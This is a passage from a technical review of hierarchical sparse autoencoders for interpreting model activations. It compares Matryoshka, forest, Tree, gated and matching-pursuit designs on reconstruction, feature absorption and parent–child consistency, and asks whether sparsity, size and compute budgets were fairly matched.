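Bussmann and colleagues took their flat baselines from SAEBench, a public collection of trained SAEs and tests for them. They trained the Matryoshka SAEs with the same hyperparameters, on the same data in the same order. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAEs explained 70 percent of the variance, against 72 percent for BatchTopK. This small deficit recurred at the other L0 values, so it is probably not an accident of one training run. Bussmann and colleagues had expected it because the nested losses limit splitting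 and absorption.

The difference in absorption was far larger. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the raw activations to detect a token's first letter, found the SAE latents that track the same letter, and counted how often these stayed off while a latent for the particular token carried the letter's direction instead. The BatchTopK SAE also used three latents on average to represent each first letter, while the Matryoshka SAE used one. First letters are easy to check, but they form a hierarchy of spelling, so a low absorption rate does not guarantee that a "dog" latent activates on every mention of a corgi.

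A BatchTopK SAE is a Matryoshka SAE with a single group of atoms, so dictionaries between the two can also be trained. Bussmann and colleagues did this with 200 million tokens, and measured reconstruction quality by how well the language model predicted text using the reconstructed activations. With three nested groups instead of five, prediction improved but absorption got worse. With ten groups, absorption improved slightly but prediction got much worse. They also tried weighting each group's loss by the number of atoms it adds, which emphasizes the full dictionary. This brought the language model's loss to about the BatchTopK level, again with more absorption. In these experiments, stronger nesting reduced absorption but made reconstruction worse, so anyone inferring hierarchy from the reconstruction–sparsity frontier would have ranked the dictionaries in roughly the opposite order to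 a ranking by lowest absorption.

The deficit also appears inside a single Matryoshka SAE. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 36,864 atoms and compared each of its five prefixes with a flat BatchTopK SAE of the same size and L0. The flat SAEs explained more of the variance, but their atoms also had more in common with one another. A smaller SAE trained on the atoms explained 55 percent of the variance in the flat atoms' directions, compared with 42 percent for the Matryoshka atoms. This fits the idea that a flat dictionary merges concepts, with the same general direction recurring in many specific atoms.

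The advantage did not appear in a test on small models that play only chess or Othello, where the rules of the game supply a list of board features that an SAE ought to find. Matryoshka SAEs recovered these features about as well as flat designs at L0 values up to 150, and slightly worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the decline at high L0 occurs because the chess model's activations have only 512 entries.

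### The forest SAE: a tie

Two additions to the training connect the four SAEs of the forest. Write $c_i(x) = f_i(x)\,d_i$ for what atom $i$ contributes to the reconstruction. For a parent $p$ with children $\text{ch}(p)$ in the next larger SAE, the coupling loss is

$$\Big\|\,c_p(x) - \sum_{i \in \text{ch}(p)} c_i(x)\Big\|_2^2 .$$

Luo and colleagues sum this over all parents, multiply the sum by 0.01 and add it to the usual reconstruction and sparsity losses. In one tree they show, the parent responds to science, technology and research in general, and one of its children responds to scientific disciplines. If only that child is active, its contribution should be close to the parent's. A child in this forest therefore repeats its parent's direction, whereas a child in a gated dictionary adds to it.

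The other addition is random substitution. When computing the reconstruction loss for one of the SAEs, Luo and colleagues give each parent a 5 percent chance of having its contribution replaced by the sum of its children's. (Their printed formula does the reverse, substituting the children 95 percent of the time. But they also say that the method reduces to independent SAEs when the coupling weight and the substitution rate are both zero, which makes sense only if the substitution rate is 5 percent.) They reassign parents every 5,000 training steps, and leave the fifth of the atoms with the weakest matches without a parent.

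The baseline is four ordinary SAEs of the same sizes, trained separately. The L0 values lie between 49.4 and 50.7.

| Atoms | Variance explained, forest | Variance explained, flat | Absorption, forest | Absorption, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.612 | 0.613 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| 4,096 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| 8,192 | 0.685 | 0.684 | 0.049 | 0.099 |
| 16,384 | 0.710 | 0.712 | 0.078 | 0.156 |

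(Luo and colleagues report one minus the absorption score. The table converts it back, so lower is better.)

The forest and flat SAEs never differ by more than 0.002 in variance explained, and which one scores higher changes from size to size. At the two larger sizes, absorption is half as high in the forest SAE as in the flat one. Results on other SAEBench tests are mixed. For example, the forest SAE's atoms are slightly easier to interpret than the flat SAE's at the two larger sizes and slightly harder at the two smaller ones. Such small differences deserve little weight, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) point out in *SynthSAEBench* that SAEBench scores vary substantially from one training run to the next.

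To compare parent–child relations, Luo and colleagues also built a tree for the flat baseline after training, using the same similarity rule. They compared the two trees in several ways. One measure is how often a parent is active when its child is. Another, the Hamming distance, counts the mismatches between a parent's actual activity and the prediction that it is active whenever at least one of its children is. The values below are for a target L0 of 50, and each cell lists the forest SAE before the flat baseline.

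| Activations | Variance explained | Parent active, given the child | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.759 / 0.759 | 0.752 / 0.651 | 23.2 / 34.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.713 / 0.714 | 0.769 / 0.662 | 21.3 / 36.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.729 / 0.727 | 0.800 / 0.729 | 19.4 / 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.988 / 0.988 | 0.347 / 0.309 | 28.7 / 46.4 |

The same happened in layer 13 at L0 values of 80 and 100, where the variance explained differed by at most 0.001 and the forest SAE had about 41 percent fewer mismatches. Dictionaries with practically the same error can therefore differ greatly in how consistently their parents and children fire together. The Qwen dictionaries explain nearly all the variance, yet when a child is active, its supposed parent is inactive about two thirds of the time.

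The improvement on the middle measure is unlikely to come from parents that are almost always on. Such a parent would score well on that measure whatever its meaning, but it would lower the reverse probability, that a given child is active when its parent is. In layer 13, that probability also rose, from 0.343 to 0.432.

The better agreement is still weak evidence about the activations, because the coupling loss directly rewards it. When Luo and colleagues removed that loss and kept the substitution, the mismatches in layer 13 rose from 21.3 to 29.7. Removing only the substitution raised them by 0.9. Most of the improvement over the baseline thus comes from the coupling loss, which would presumably increase agreement to some extent in any data.

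The tie in reconstruction is partly due to the settings Luo and colleagues chose, which were meant to keep reconstruction as good as possible. They found that a heavier coupling loss or more frequent substitution further improved parent–child agreement but eventually lowered the variance explained. Their results show that a considerable amount of agreement is possible before reconstruction visibly worsens.

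### The Tree SAE: a win

The Tree SAE arranges its atoms in levels, two or four in the experiments, and each atom has either a parent in an earlier level or no parent. Atoms without a parent can fire freely. The gating rule applies at every level, so when an atom is active, all its ancestors are active too.

Cao and colleagues argue that such a rule does not by itself create meaningful families. One latent in their own four-level SAE fires on about 20 percent of tokens and has no recognisable meaning. Its atom lies close to the direction in which the activations vary most. Many specific latents never fire without it, so by the rule alone they would all count as its children. They therefore add a requirement that parent and child should both help to reconstruct the child's concept. To encourage this, they use a loss much like the Matryoshka one. If $\hat{x}_t$ is the part of the reconstruction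 that comes from level $t$, the loss for $L$ levels is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big\|\,x - \sum_{t=1}^{l}\hat{x}_t\Big\|_2^2 .$$

Since the first level has to reconstruct the activation alone, a parent cannot leave the work to its children.

Because of gating, an atom whose parent rarely fires gets few training updates and may stop firing altogether. Cao and colleagues therefore move children between parents during training. Each parent $p$ has a capacity $C_p$, the training loss accumulated over the inputs on which it fires, so parents that fire often or reconstruct poorly have a high capacity. If a parent has $k_p$ children, each child's share is $C_p/k_p$. The algorithm distributes children to make the smallest share as large as possible. With two parents of capacity 90 and 30 and four children to place, it gives three to the first parent and one to the second, so every child has a share of 30.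 Only atoms that have been inactive for 10 million tokens move. In a four-level SAE with an L0 of 32, almost no atoms were dead after 40,000 training steps, whereas without the moves 8 percent of the atoms at the third level were dead.

Halfway through training, Cao and colleagues detach each atom that is still dead from its parent, so that it can fire whether or not the parent does. They report that this improves reconstruction, so part of the Tree SAE's performance comes from relaxing the tree constraint.

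The researchers compared the Tree SAE with a flat TopK SAE, a Matryoshka SAE with two or four prefixes, and the matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical*. To divide the active latents among the levels, they measured how many latents a Matryoshka SAE uses in each prefix group and rounded to whole numbers, for example 26 and 6 for a total of 32. For the matching-pursuit SAE, they set only a maximum number of active latents and reported the average number used.

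The Tree SAE explained more variance and had a lower downstream loss than both the TopK and the Matryoshka SAE. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction by a wide margin. Cao and colleagues plot the reconstruction–sparsity frontier without giving the values, but they describe the Tree SAE's lead as "a substantial gap". The methods ranked quite differently on the other measures.

| Measure | Tree SAE | Matryoshka SAE | TopK SAE | Matching-pursuit SAE |
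|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | second | behind the Tree SAE | behind the Tree SAE | best |
| Absorption and splitting | low | low | higher | highest |
| Similarity between atoms | low | lowest | higher | highest |
| Interpretability | high | high | slightly lower at an L0 of 80 | lowest |
| Valid parent–child pairs | most | fewer | fewer | fewer |

The interpretability scores come from a language model that reads examples of when a latent fires and then predicts how strongly it will fire on others. To count parent–child pairs, Cao and colleagues drew 100 parents at random from the half of the latents that fire most often, and took the five most likely children of each. For every child, they trained a linear probe to find the direction of the child's concept. They counted a pair as valid if both the parent's and the child's atoms were among the five closest to that direction. The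 Tree SAE found substantially more valid pairs than the other designs. But as with the forest SAE, the training favours this result. Cao and colleagues show, for a simplified case with one parent and one child, that their loss pushes both atoms towards the child's concept.

In this comparison, better reconstruction clearly did not guarantee better results on the tests of hierarchy. The matching-pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction–sparsity trade-off but did worse than even the flat TopK SAE on absorption and splitting. The Tree and Matryoshka SAEs had similar absorption results but very different reconstruction results. The absorption test may be somewhat unfair to matching pursuit, because it requires a general latent to fire alongside specific ones, while matching pursuit's kind of hierarchy concerns the angles between atoms. Its poor score shows that it lacks the hierarchy Cao and colleagues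 were looking for, but it may still have found the kind its designers had in mind.

The containment argument implies that the tree alone cannot explain why the Tree SAE outperformed the TopK SAE. Either the TopK SAE fell further short of its optimum than the Tree SAE did, or their budgets were less equal than they appear.

The lead also came from a single small language model. Cao and colleagues tested dictionaries of 6,144 atoms at an L0 of 8 and 49,152 atoms at an L0 of 64. The Tree SAE had less splitting and absorption than the Matryoshka SAE with the smaller dictionary and about the same with the larger one.

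### Repeated runs on images

Grandien and colleagues, who had not designed any of the competing dictionaries, trained six designs on three kinds of image representation, each with three random seeds, about 6,140 atoms and an L0 of 64. The representations came from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions; DINOv2, which is trained on images alone; and the residual stream of Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. The six designs included two kinds of Matryoshka SAE, but not the forest SAE or the Tree SAE. One Matryoshka SAE has nested dictionaries, as in Bussmann and colleagues' design. The other uses the whole dictionary but reconstructs each input several times, with 64 active latents, then 128, and so on. Another design, EWG-SAE, divides the atoms into separate groups and penalises activity more in some groups than in others.

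The table shows the unexplained variance, so lower is better. The last column gives the number of atoms in the hierarchy that Grandien and colleagues extracted from the CLIP dictionaries. They linked two atoms as parent and child if the parent was active at least 90 percent of the time that the child was active.

| Design | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma-4 | Atoms in the CLIP hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
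| Matching pursuit | 0.061 | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0 |
| TopK (flat) | 0.110 | 0.203 | 0.192 | 2,120 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 0.107 | 0.222 | 0.215 | 1,012 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 0.112 | 0.232 | 0.205 | 3,341 |
| EWG-SAE | 0.136 | 0.304 | 0.185 | 974 |
| Gated two-level SAE | 0.115 | 0.265 | 0.217 | 6,137 (built in) |

Matching pursuit again reconstructed best, and on CLIP it left about half as much variance unexplained as TopK did. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries did worse than TopK on DINOv2 and Gemma-4, consistent with the Gemma-2-2B result, but slightly better on CLIP. The gated two-level SAE did worse than TopK on all three models, although its designers had reported a better reconstruction–sparsity trade-off than a flat SAE's on language-model activations.

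Results varied little between seeds. On CLIP, the standard deviation was 0.0009 for the TopK SAE and 0.0003 for the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, while the gap between them was 0.0033. Chance in training is therefore unlikely to explain the Matryoshka SAE's better result. The learning rate still could, because Grandien and colleagues trained the TopK SAE with a rate five times as high, and repeating the runs with new seeds does not remove that difference.

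The Matryoshka results do not show that a better trade-off is a sign of hierarchy. A Matryoshka SAE came out ahead on CLIP but not on DINOv2, yet the measures of hierarchy show broadly the same pattern for all three sources. On CLIP, that SAE's hierarchy was less than half the size of the one in the flat TopK SAE. Grandien and colleagues also checked whether its children were more specific than their parents, by comparing how similar the images are on which each latent fires, and the result was close to chance. The Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity reconstructed CLIP slightly worse than TopK, but it had the largest and deepest hierarchy of all the designs whose hierarchy was not built in.

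In the gated two-level SAE, the gate guarantees that parents and children fire together, but almost none of the children were more specific than their parents. Co-firing therefore does not establish a hierarchy of meaning, and counting the atoms in the SAE's hierarchy would be as misleading as relying on its reconstruction error.

The empty hierarchy for matching pursuit also calls for caution. The method for building hierarchies depends on atoms firing together, and Grandien and colleagues suggest that matching pursuit makes similar atoms less likely to do so, because each choice removes part of what the next atom could have explained. When they linked atoms by a different measure of similarity, they obtained a hierarchy from matching pursuit's CLIP dictionary, but its children were almost never more specific than their parents either.

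### Data with a known hierarchy

Nobody knows in advance whether real activations are hierarchical, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a hierarchy into the synthetic activations they generated for *SynthSAEBench*. They placed 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees. A child feature can be present only if its parent is, at most one child of each parent is present at a time, and a child's strength scales with its parent's. Each activation contains 34 features on average. They then trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms at L0 values from 15 to 45, using five seeds for each value. They deliberately made the dictionaries too small to hold every feature, as dictionaries for language models probably are.

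Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew the true features, so they paired atoms with features one to one and measured how closely the directions matched. They also tested how well each latent detected its feature. The Matryoshka SAE did best on both measures, although it explained less of the variance than other designs. Its lead disappeared at low L0, which they attribute to dead latents.

Inferring hierarchy from a good reconstruction–sparsity trade-off requires that good reconstruction be likely when the data are hierarchical. Here the data were hierarchical by construction, and the Matryoshka SAE still reconstructed them poorly. Its slightly worse result on Gemma-2-2B is therefore no reason to doubt that the activations there are hierarchical.

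Matching pursuit, by contrast, reconstructed well without learning the true features. The 16,384 features cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, so each overlaps slightly with many others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that matching pursuit uses these accidental overlaps to reduce its error. Such overlaps arise whenever there are more features than dimensions, so matching pursuit could gain the same advantage on data with no hierarchy.

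## Were sparsity, size and compute really equal?

Muchane and colleagues reported that their gated two-level SAE reconstructs a language model's activations much better than a flat TopK SAE does. Grandien and colleagues tested the same design on image representations, and it reconstructed them worse than TopK did. The two experiments differed in their data and in how closely they matched the SAEs' budgets. In the language-model experiment, the gated SAE had up to twice as many active latents as the flat one and about five times as many parameters. In the image experiment, both quantities were nearly equal.

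### How the gated two-level SAE works

The top level is an ordinary TopK SAE. Its encoder scores every parent atom against the activation $x$ and keeps the 32 highest scores, which gives a set $S$ of active parents with latents $z_j$. Each parent also has a small SAE of its own, which works in a subspace of only four or eight dimensions. For every parent $j$ in $S$, a matrix $A_j$ projects $x$ down to this subspace, a small encoder $E_j$ scores the parent's children there, and only the best child stays on. A small decoder $D_j$ and a second projection $B_j$ then turn the child's latent back into a full-sized vector. In outline, the reconstruction is

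$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j \in S} \big( z_j\, d_j + B_j D_j\, y_j \big), \qquad y_j = \text{Top1}(E_j A_j x),$$

where $y_j$ has a single nonzero entry. For a token about a corgi, the first term might supply "dog" and the second whatever sets corgis apart. The small SAEs of inactive parents do not run, which keeps the design cheap.

The training loss has four parts:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 \;+\; 0.1\,\Big\|x - \sum_{j \in S} z_j d_j\Big\|_2^2 \;+\; 0.1\,R_{\text{orth}} \;+\; 0.001\,R_{1}.$$

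The second part rewards parents that reconstruct the activation without their children. It resembles the loss on an early prefix of a Matryoshka SAE, but with a tenth of the weight. $R_{\text{orth}}$ is an orthogonality penalty and $R_1$ is an L1 penalty. Muchane and colleagues tried removing each penalty in small dictionaries trained on Gemma-2-2B's unembedding vectors (one per vocabulary token, used to predict the next token). They saw no obvious change in interpretability or hierarchy. They kept the orthogonality penalty because it reduces the number of dead latents, and the L1 penalty so that the number of useful latents could vary, since very weak latents were often meaningless.

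### The reported gains

For the main experiment, Muchane and colleagues collected about a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B on Wikipedia articles in English and many other languages. They trained every dictionary on this data for four epochs. The flat baseline was a TopK SAE with 32 active latents. It reconstructed activations about as well as the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the same family of models.

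Muchane and colleagues plot the unexplained variance and a normalised downstream loss for several dictionary sizes. Adding children improved reconstruction, an effect they call "dramatic". They also report that a gated SAE with 64 children per parent matched a larger flat SAE with a quarter of the compute. Every dictionary in these plots had a top-level $k$ of 32, so they compare sizes at one nominal sparsity and do not trace a frontier across L0 values.

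The gated SAE also did better on two other tests. Absorption on the first-letter task was lower and rose more slowly as dictionaries grew. In the second test, Muchane and colleagues had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. Between English and French, an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16 differed in the gated SAE, compared with 9.8 in the flat one, and the gap was similar for the other five language pairs. If the eight latents from the gated SAE were all parents, the test is somewhat biased towards it, because the children could represent any detail specific to one language.

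Muchane and colleagues' own caution about better reconstruction still applies here, because the gate restricts when a child can fire but allows a lot of added capacity.

### Counting what each dictionary had

The gated SAE has 16,384 parents with 16 children each. With 32 active parents and one child for each, up to 64 latents contribute to a reconstruction, compared with 32 in the flat baseline.

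The activations have 2,304 entries, so the top level has $2 \times 2{,}304 \times 16{,}384 \approx 75.5$ million parameters in its encoder and decoder. A flat SAE with 16,384 atoms has the same number. With 16 children, each small SAE works in four dimensions, and its two projections and its own encoder and decoder need

$$2 \times 2{,}304 \times 4 \;+\; 2 \times 4 \times 16 = 18{,}560$$

parameters. Over all 16,384 parents, this adds about 304 million, for a total of 380 million. The number of atoms rises from 16,384 to 278,528.

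Neither the paper nor its appendices describe a flat baseline with 64 active latents, or one with as many parameters as the gated SAE. The published comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of a larger budget. Extra atoms alone can matter a good deal, as they did in Luo and colleagues' flat baselines.

The children would probably lower the reconstruction error even if the activations had no hierarchy of concepts. On the tokens where a parent fires, the part of the activation it doesn't explain usually varies more in some directions than others. A small SAE that learns those directions reduces the error, whether its children represent narrower versions of the parent's concept or just common patterns in the unexplained part.

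The true number of active latents is probably between 32 and 64, because many children contribute very little. In one of the small dictionaries trained on unembedding vectors, "Queen" activated a parent for words like "king" at 0.53, while the chosen child's latent was −0.0009. (The design's activation function lets slightly negative values through.) Muchane and colleagues say that low-level latents are usually weak and that they saw similar behaviour on activations from inside the model. A count of nonzero latents would include such a child, even though removing it would change almost nothing if its atom had ordinary length. A flat SAE with $k = 64$ would therefore be a slightly generous baseline. To find a closer match, one could switch off all children below a small threshold, check that the error stays the same, and count the latents that remain.

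### What can be held equal

Researchers can match at least six quantities: active latents, atoms, parameters, operations per token, training tokens and tuning effort. Matching all of them at once is usually impossible. The table shows several flat dictionaries that could be a baseline for the gated SAE with 16,384 parents. The last column gives the number of multiplications in one forward pass, assuming the program skips every atom and small SAE not in use.

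| Dictionary | Active latents | Atoms | Parameters (millions) | Multiplications per token (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated two-level SAE | up to 64 | 278,528 | 380 | 38.4 |
| Flat, as published | 32 | 16,384 | 75.5 | 37.8 |
| Flat, same active latents | 64 | 16,384 | 75.5 | 37.9 |
| Flat, same active latents and operations | 64 | about 16,600 | 76.5 | 38.4 |
| Flat, same active latents and parameters | 64 | about 82,400 | 380 | 190 |
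| Flat, same active latents and atoms | 64 | 278,528 | 1,283 | 642 |

The published flat baseline uses nearly as many operations as the gated SAE. Nearly all the operations in either design go into scoring the top-level atoms, and running 32 small SAEs adds less than 2 percent. Training compute was close too. Muchane and colleagues note that the flat SAE's extra loss for reviving dead latents, which the gated SAE doesn't use, takes as much compute as the hierarchy adds. Their comparison is reasonable for someone who wants the best reconstruction for a given amount of compute. There is also precedent for matching compute. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the Gated SAE (the flat design with a similar name) keeps its advantage in L0 at many sites under this condition.

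Matching the number of operations is the wrong choice for an inference about hierarchy, because the gate itself lets an SAE add atoms with little extra compute. The containment argument applies only to the flat dictionary in the last row. Leaving aside slightly negative latents, that dictionary could copy any code of the gated SAE, so its best possible error is at least as low, but it would need 17 times as many operations. The row with matched parameters is a compromise. It equalises the amount of information that training can store in the weights, but the flat dictionary has fewer directions to choose from, because the gated SAE saves parameters by confining each family of children to four dimensions.

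Muchane and colleagues' example of equal performance shows that the choice can reverse a ranking. They describe the flat SAE as having "32 top-level features", which probably means 32,768 atoms. If the gated SAE had 8,192 parents, it would use about a quarter as many operations as the flat SAE, which matches what they report. At those sizes, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

| | Gated, 8,192 parents with 64 children each | Flat, 32,768 atoms | Lower |
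|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplications per token | 20 million | 76 million | gated |
| Active latents | up to 64 | 32 | flat |
| Parameters | 348 million | 151 million | flat |
| Atoms | 532,480 | 32,768 | flat |

The gated and flat SAEs reconstruct about equally well, so the one with the smaller budget is more efficient. The gated SAE uses fewer operations, but the flat SAE has the smaller budget on the other three measures.

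Training two SAEs on the same number of tokens does not give every atom the same number of examples. With 32 of 16,384 parents active, a parent fires on one token in 512 on average. Its 16 children share those tokens, so each fires on about one in 8,192. More training could therefore help the gated SAE more than the flat one. Tuning effort is the hardest to match, because papers normally list the final settings but not all the ones tried. A new design often has more settings to choose, which here include the number of children, the size of the subspaces and the weights of three additional loss terms.

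### A closer match on images

Grandien and colleagues came much closer to equal budgets. Their gated SAE had 361 parents with 16 children each, for a total of 6,137 atoms, and used 32 parents and 32 children at a time. The flat TopK SAE had 6,144 atoms and 64 active latents. For CLIP representations, which have 768 entries, the parameter counts were also close, at about 9.6 million for the gated SAE and 9.4 million for the flat one. The flat SAE had slightly better reconstruction on CLIP and a larger advantage on DINOv2.

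The two SAEs did not use equal compute. On CLIP, the gated SAE uses about 1.1 million multiplications per input and the flat SAE 4.8 million. A flat SAE limited to 1.1 million multiplications would have fewer than 1,400 atoms and might well have had a worse reconstruction–sparsity trade-off than the gated SAE.

The training schedules differed too, because Grandien and colleagues followed the original recipe for each design. On CLIP and DINOv2, the gated SAE was trained for 100 passes through the data in batches of 32,512, while the flat SAE was trained for 30 passes in batches of 1,024. Despite the extra passes, the gated SAE received only about a tenth as many weight updates, so it may have been undertrained. On the other hand, the flat SAE was trained without the extra loss that Muchane and colleagues had used to revive dead latents in their baseline.

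The results for Gemma-4 are harder to interpret. The gated SAE left more variance unexplained than the flat one, but its reconstructions had a higher cosine similarity to the originals (0.945 against 0.899). The squared cosine should be close to one minus the unexplained variance, as it is for the other five designs, but for the gated SAE it is far higher. One possible reason is that this design has no bias terms, so its two scores may have come from vectors that were centred differently. Until someone explains the mismatch, the CLIP and DINOv2 results are better evidence.

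Parents in this test also fired unusually often. With 32 of 361 active, an average parent fires on 9 percent of inputs, compared with 0.2 percent in the language-model experiment. A parent that fires this often can hardly represent something as specific as "dog". The flat SAE's lead shows that gating does not always improve reconstruction when active latents, atoms and parameters match. It does not show how a flat SAE with 64 active latents would have done on Gemma-2-2B.

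### Should a parent count if its child implies it?

Muchane and colleagues' nominal sparsity of 32 is defensible, even though 64 atoms are active. Each active parent has exactly one active child, so listing the 32 active children also identifies their parents.

The argument for leaving parents out of the L0 count is that researchers want few active latents so that a person can understand a code quickly, and someone who reads "corgi" does not also need to be told "dog". In a generalisation hierarchy, as Grandien and colleagues define it, an active child should always come with an active parent, so listing the parent adds no information about which atoms are active. Counting the parent also penalises faithful codes. In the animal–bird example, the absorbed dictionary had the lower L0, but both dictionaries have an L0 of 0.2 if the "animal" latent is not counted whenever "bird" is active.

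The argument for counting the parents is that their latents carry their own information. The decoder uses one number for "dog" and another for the corgi-specific part. The gated two-level SAE does not fix the ratio between these numbers, so they can vary independently, and when they do, a single flat atom cannot reproduce both. If the ratio were fixed, the pair would act as one merged atom and should count as one.

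An identity from Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, makes the cost of a parent precise. Suppose that a child's atom contains some of its parent's direction, so that $d_c = \delta\, d_p + r_c$, where $\delta$ is the size of the shared part and $r_c$ is what remains. Then, for one parent,

$$z_c\, d_c + z_p\, d_p \;=\; z_c\, r_c + (z_p + \delta z_c)\, d_p .$$

The two sides give the same reconstruction, but on the right the child's atom no longer contains the parent's direction, and the parent's latent is larger to compensate. If the parent was already active, both sides use two latents. If it was inactive because the child had absorbed it, the left side uses one latent and the right side uses two. Turning an absorbed code into a faithful one therefore adds exactly one active latent without changing the error. A rule that ignores implied parents does not count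 this extra latent.

For a claim about reconstruction at equal sparsity, the parent and child latents should both count, because the decoder uses both values. Ignoring implied parents makes sense for a claim about how easy a code is to read, provided that they are also ignored in the flat dictionary. Flat dictionaries also contain specific latents that rarely fire without a more general one, and the hierarchy that Grandien and colleagues extracted from their flat CLIP dictionary consists of such pairs. Papers could report L0 with and without implied parents. A measure in bits would count the choice of an atom and the size of its latent separately.

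### Budgets in later work

The HiSAE in *Digging Deeper* follows the gated two-level design but allows far more active children. It has 4,096 parents with 512 children each. Up to 32 parents are active, with 16 active children each, so a code can contain $32 + 32 \times 16 = 544$ latents from a dictionary of 2.1 million atoms. The earlier, two-level version of the method used a flat BatchTopK SAE with 12,288 atoms and an average of 32 active latents. This flat SAE trains for 300 epochs, compared with at most 100 for the HiSAE.

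Sparsity hardly limits either dictionary here. Both encode an image classifier's concept embeddings, which have only 16 entries each. Sixteen suitable atoms can reconstruct any such vector exactly, so even 32 active latents are more than the task requires. Comparing the two dictionaries' reconstructions would therefore mean very little, and *Digging Deeper* does not compare them. It looks for finer concepts, such as "red apple" within "apple", and measures how accurately a classifier trained on the discovered concepts predicts them. On a synthetic dataset of kitchen scenes, the much larger budget did not produce more accurate concepts. The average score was 0.79 with the HiSAE and 0.80 with the flat SAE, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

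Shen and colleagues set a target of 50 active latents for all the designs they compare on Gemma-2-2B, including their own, in which an atom may have several parents. The actual L0 can still differ between designs. The Tree SAE selects its latents and then switches off any child whose parent is inactive, without choosing a replacement, so fewer than 50 may remain. Here, the mismatch puts the hierarchical dictionary at a disadvantage. The number of atoms can also change, because Shen and colleagues' method adds atoms during training wherever the reconstruction keeps missing the same direction. L0 therefore has to be measured after gating, and the number of atoms at the end of training.

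## Could the gain come from easier optimisation?

Two dictionaries with equal budgets can differ in how well their encoders choose latents and in how close training brings their atoms to the best ones. Hierarchical designs often change both the encoder and the training. Either change can lower reconstruction error, even on activations that contain no hierarchy.

### Three parts of the error

The containment argument put everything that separates a trained dictionary from its optimum into a single gap, $g$. That gap has two parts. For a trained dictionary $D$, let $E(\mathcal{C}, D)$ be the average error when every activation gets the best code that uses a set of atoms from $\mathcal{C}$. Then

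$$\text{error} = E(\mathcal{C}) + \underbrace{\big(E(\mathcal{C}, D) - E(\mathcal{C})\big)}_{\text{incomplete training}} + \underbrace{\big(\text{error} - E(\mathcal{C}, D)\big)}_{\text{amortisation gap}}.$$

The incomplete-training term covers error from atoms that point in the wrong direction or never fire. The amortisation gap is the error the encoder adds when it fails to find the best code for the atoms it has. A tree cannot lower the optimum $E(\mathcal{C})$ at equal budgets, so any advantage of a hierarchical dictionary must come from these two terms.

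These terms affect each other because gradient descent fits the atoms to the codes the encoder produces. A weak encoder can therefore lead to worse atoms as well as worse codes.

### Matching pursuit by hand

The matching-pursuit SAE has no separate encoder matrix. At each step, it selects the atom with the largest dot product with the residual and uses that dot product as the latent.

Suppose a dictionary has three atoms of length one, $a = (1, 0, 0)$, $b = (0, 1, 0)$ and $c = (\tfrac23, \tfrac23, \tfrac13)$. The activation is $x = 3a + 2.4b = (3,\ 2.4,\ 0)$, so the concepts that $a$ and $b$ represent are present and the concept that $c$ represents is not. None of the three is a parent of another. Matching pursuit with two active latents proceeds as follows.

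| | Residual | Dot product with $a$ | with $b$ | with $c$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | $(3,\ 2.4,\ 0)$ | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 | $c$, latent 3.6 |
| Step 2 | $(0.6,\ 0,\ -1.2)$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | $a$, latent 0.6 |
| End | $(0,\ 0,\ -1.2)$ | | | | squared error 1.44 |

An encoder that computes the same dot products once and keeps the two largest also chooses $c$ and $a$, but with latents of 3.6 and 3.0. These atoms point partly the same way, so the reconstruction counts their shared part twice, giving $(5.4,\ 2.4,\ 1.2)$ and a squared error of 7.2. Matching pursuit has 80 percent less error with the same two atoms. Neither method finds the correct code, which uses $a$ and $b$ and has no error.

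Let $p$ be the first atom's dot product with the activation and $\rho$ the cosine between the two chosen atoms. If both methods choose the same pair, the one-shot encoder's squared error is higher by exactly $\rho^2 p^2$, which here is $(\tfrac23)^2 \times 3.6^2 = 5.76$. The difference is zero only if the atoms are perpendicular, and a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions cannot have only perpendicular atoms. The formula does not depend on whether one concept is a kind of another.

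A trained SAE does better than this one-shot encoder because it learns its encoder weights separately and can discount frequent overlaps. But it still applies the same matrix to every activation, whichever other atoms are active. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove that this limits which codes it can recover. They consider $N$ features, of which up to $K \ge 2$ are active at once, compressed into $M < N$ dimensions so that an ideal algorithm could still recover every code. An encoder with one matrix and a nonlinearity cannot, because its $N$ outputs before the nonlinearity are linear functions of only $M$ numbers and so cannot vary independently enough to produce every code. The theorem does not give the size of the gap between this encoder and the ideal algorithm. It also makes no assumption about hierarchy,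 so it applies to both flat and hierarchical dictionaries with an ordinary encoder.

### Better encoders on data without a hierarchy

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on synthetic data with 16 independent features, three of them active at a time, in eight dimensions. In one experiment they fixed the correct dictionary and trained only the encoder. Adding a hidden layer to the encoder raised the correlation between its latents and the true ones by nearly 10 percent, and finding the latents for each activation by iterative optimisation did better still. In another experiment they trained the dictionary too. Sparse coding, which optimises the latents for each activation separately, matched the true latents over 10 percent better than an SAE did, and the true dictionary atoms about 10 percent better. With these independent features, better encoding improved the atoms as well as the latents.

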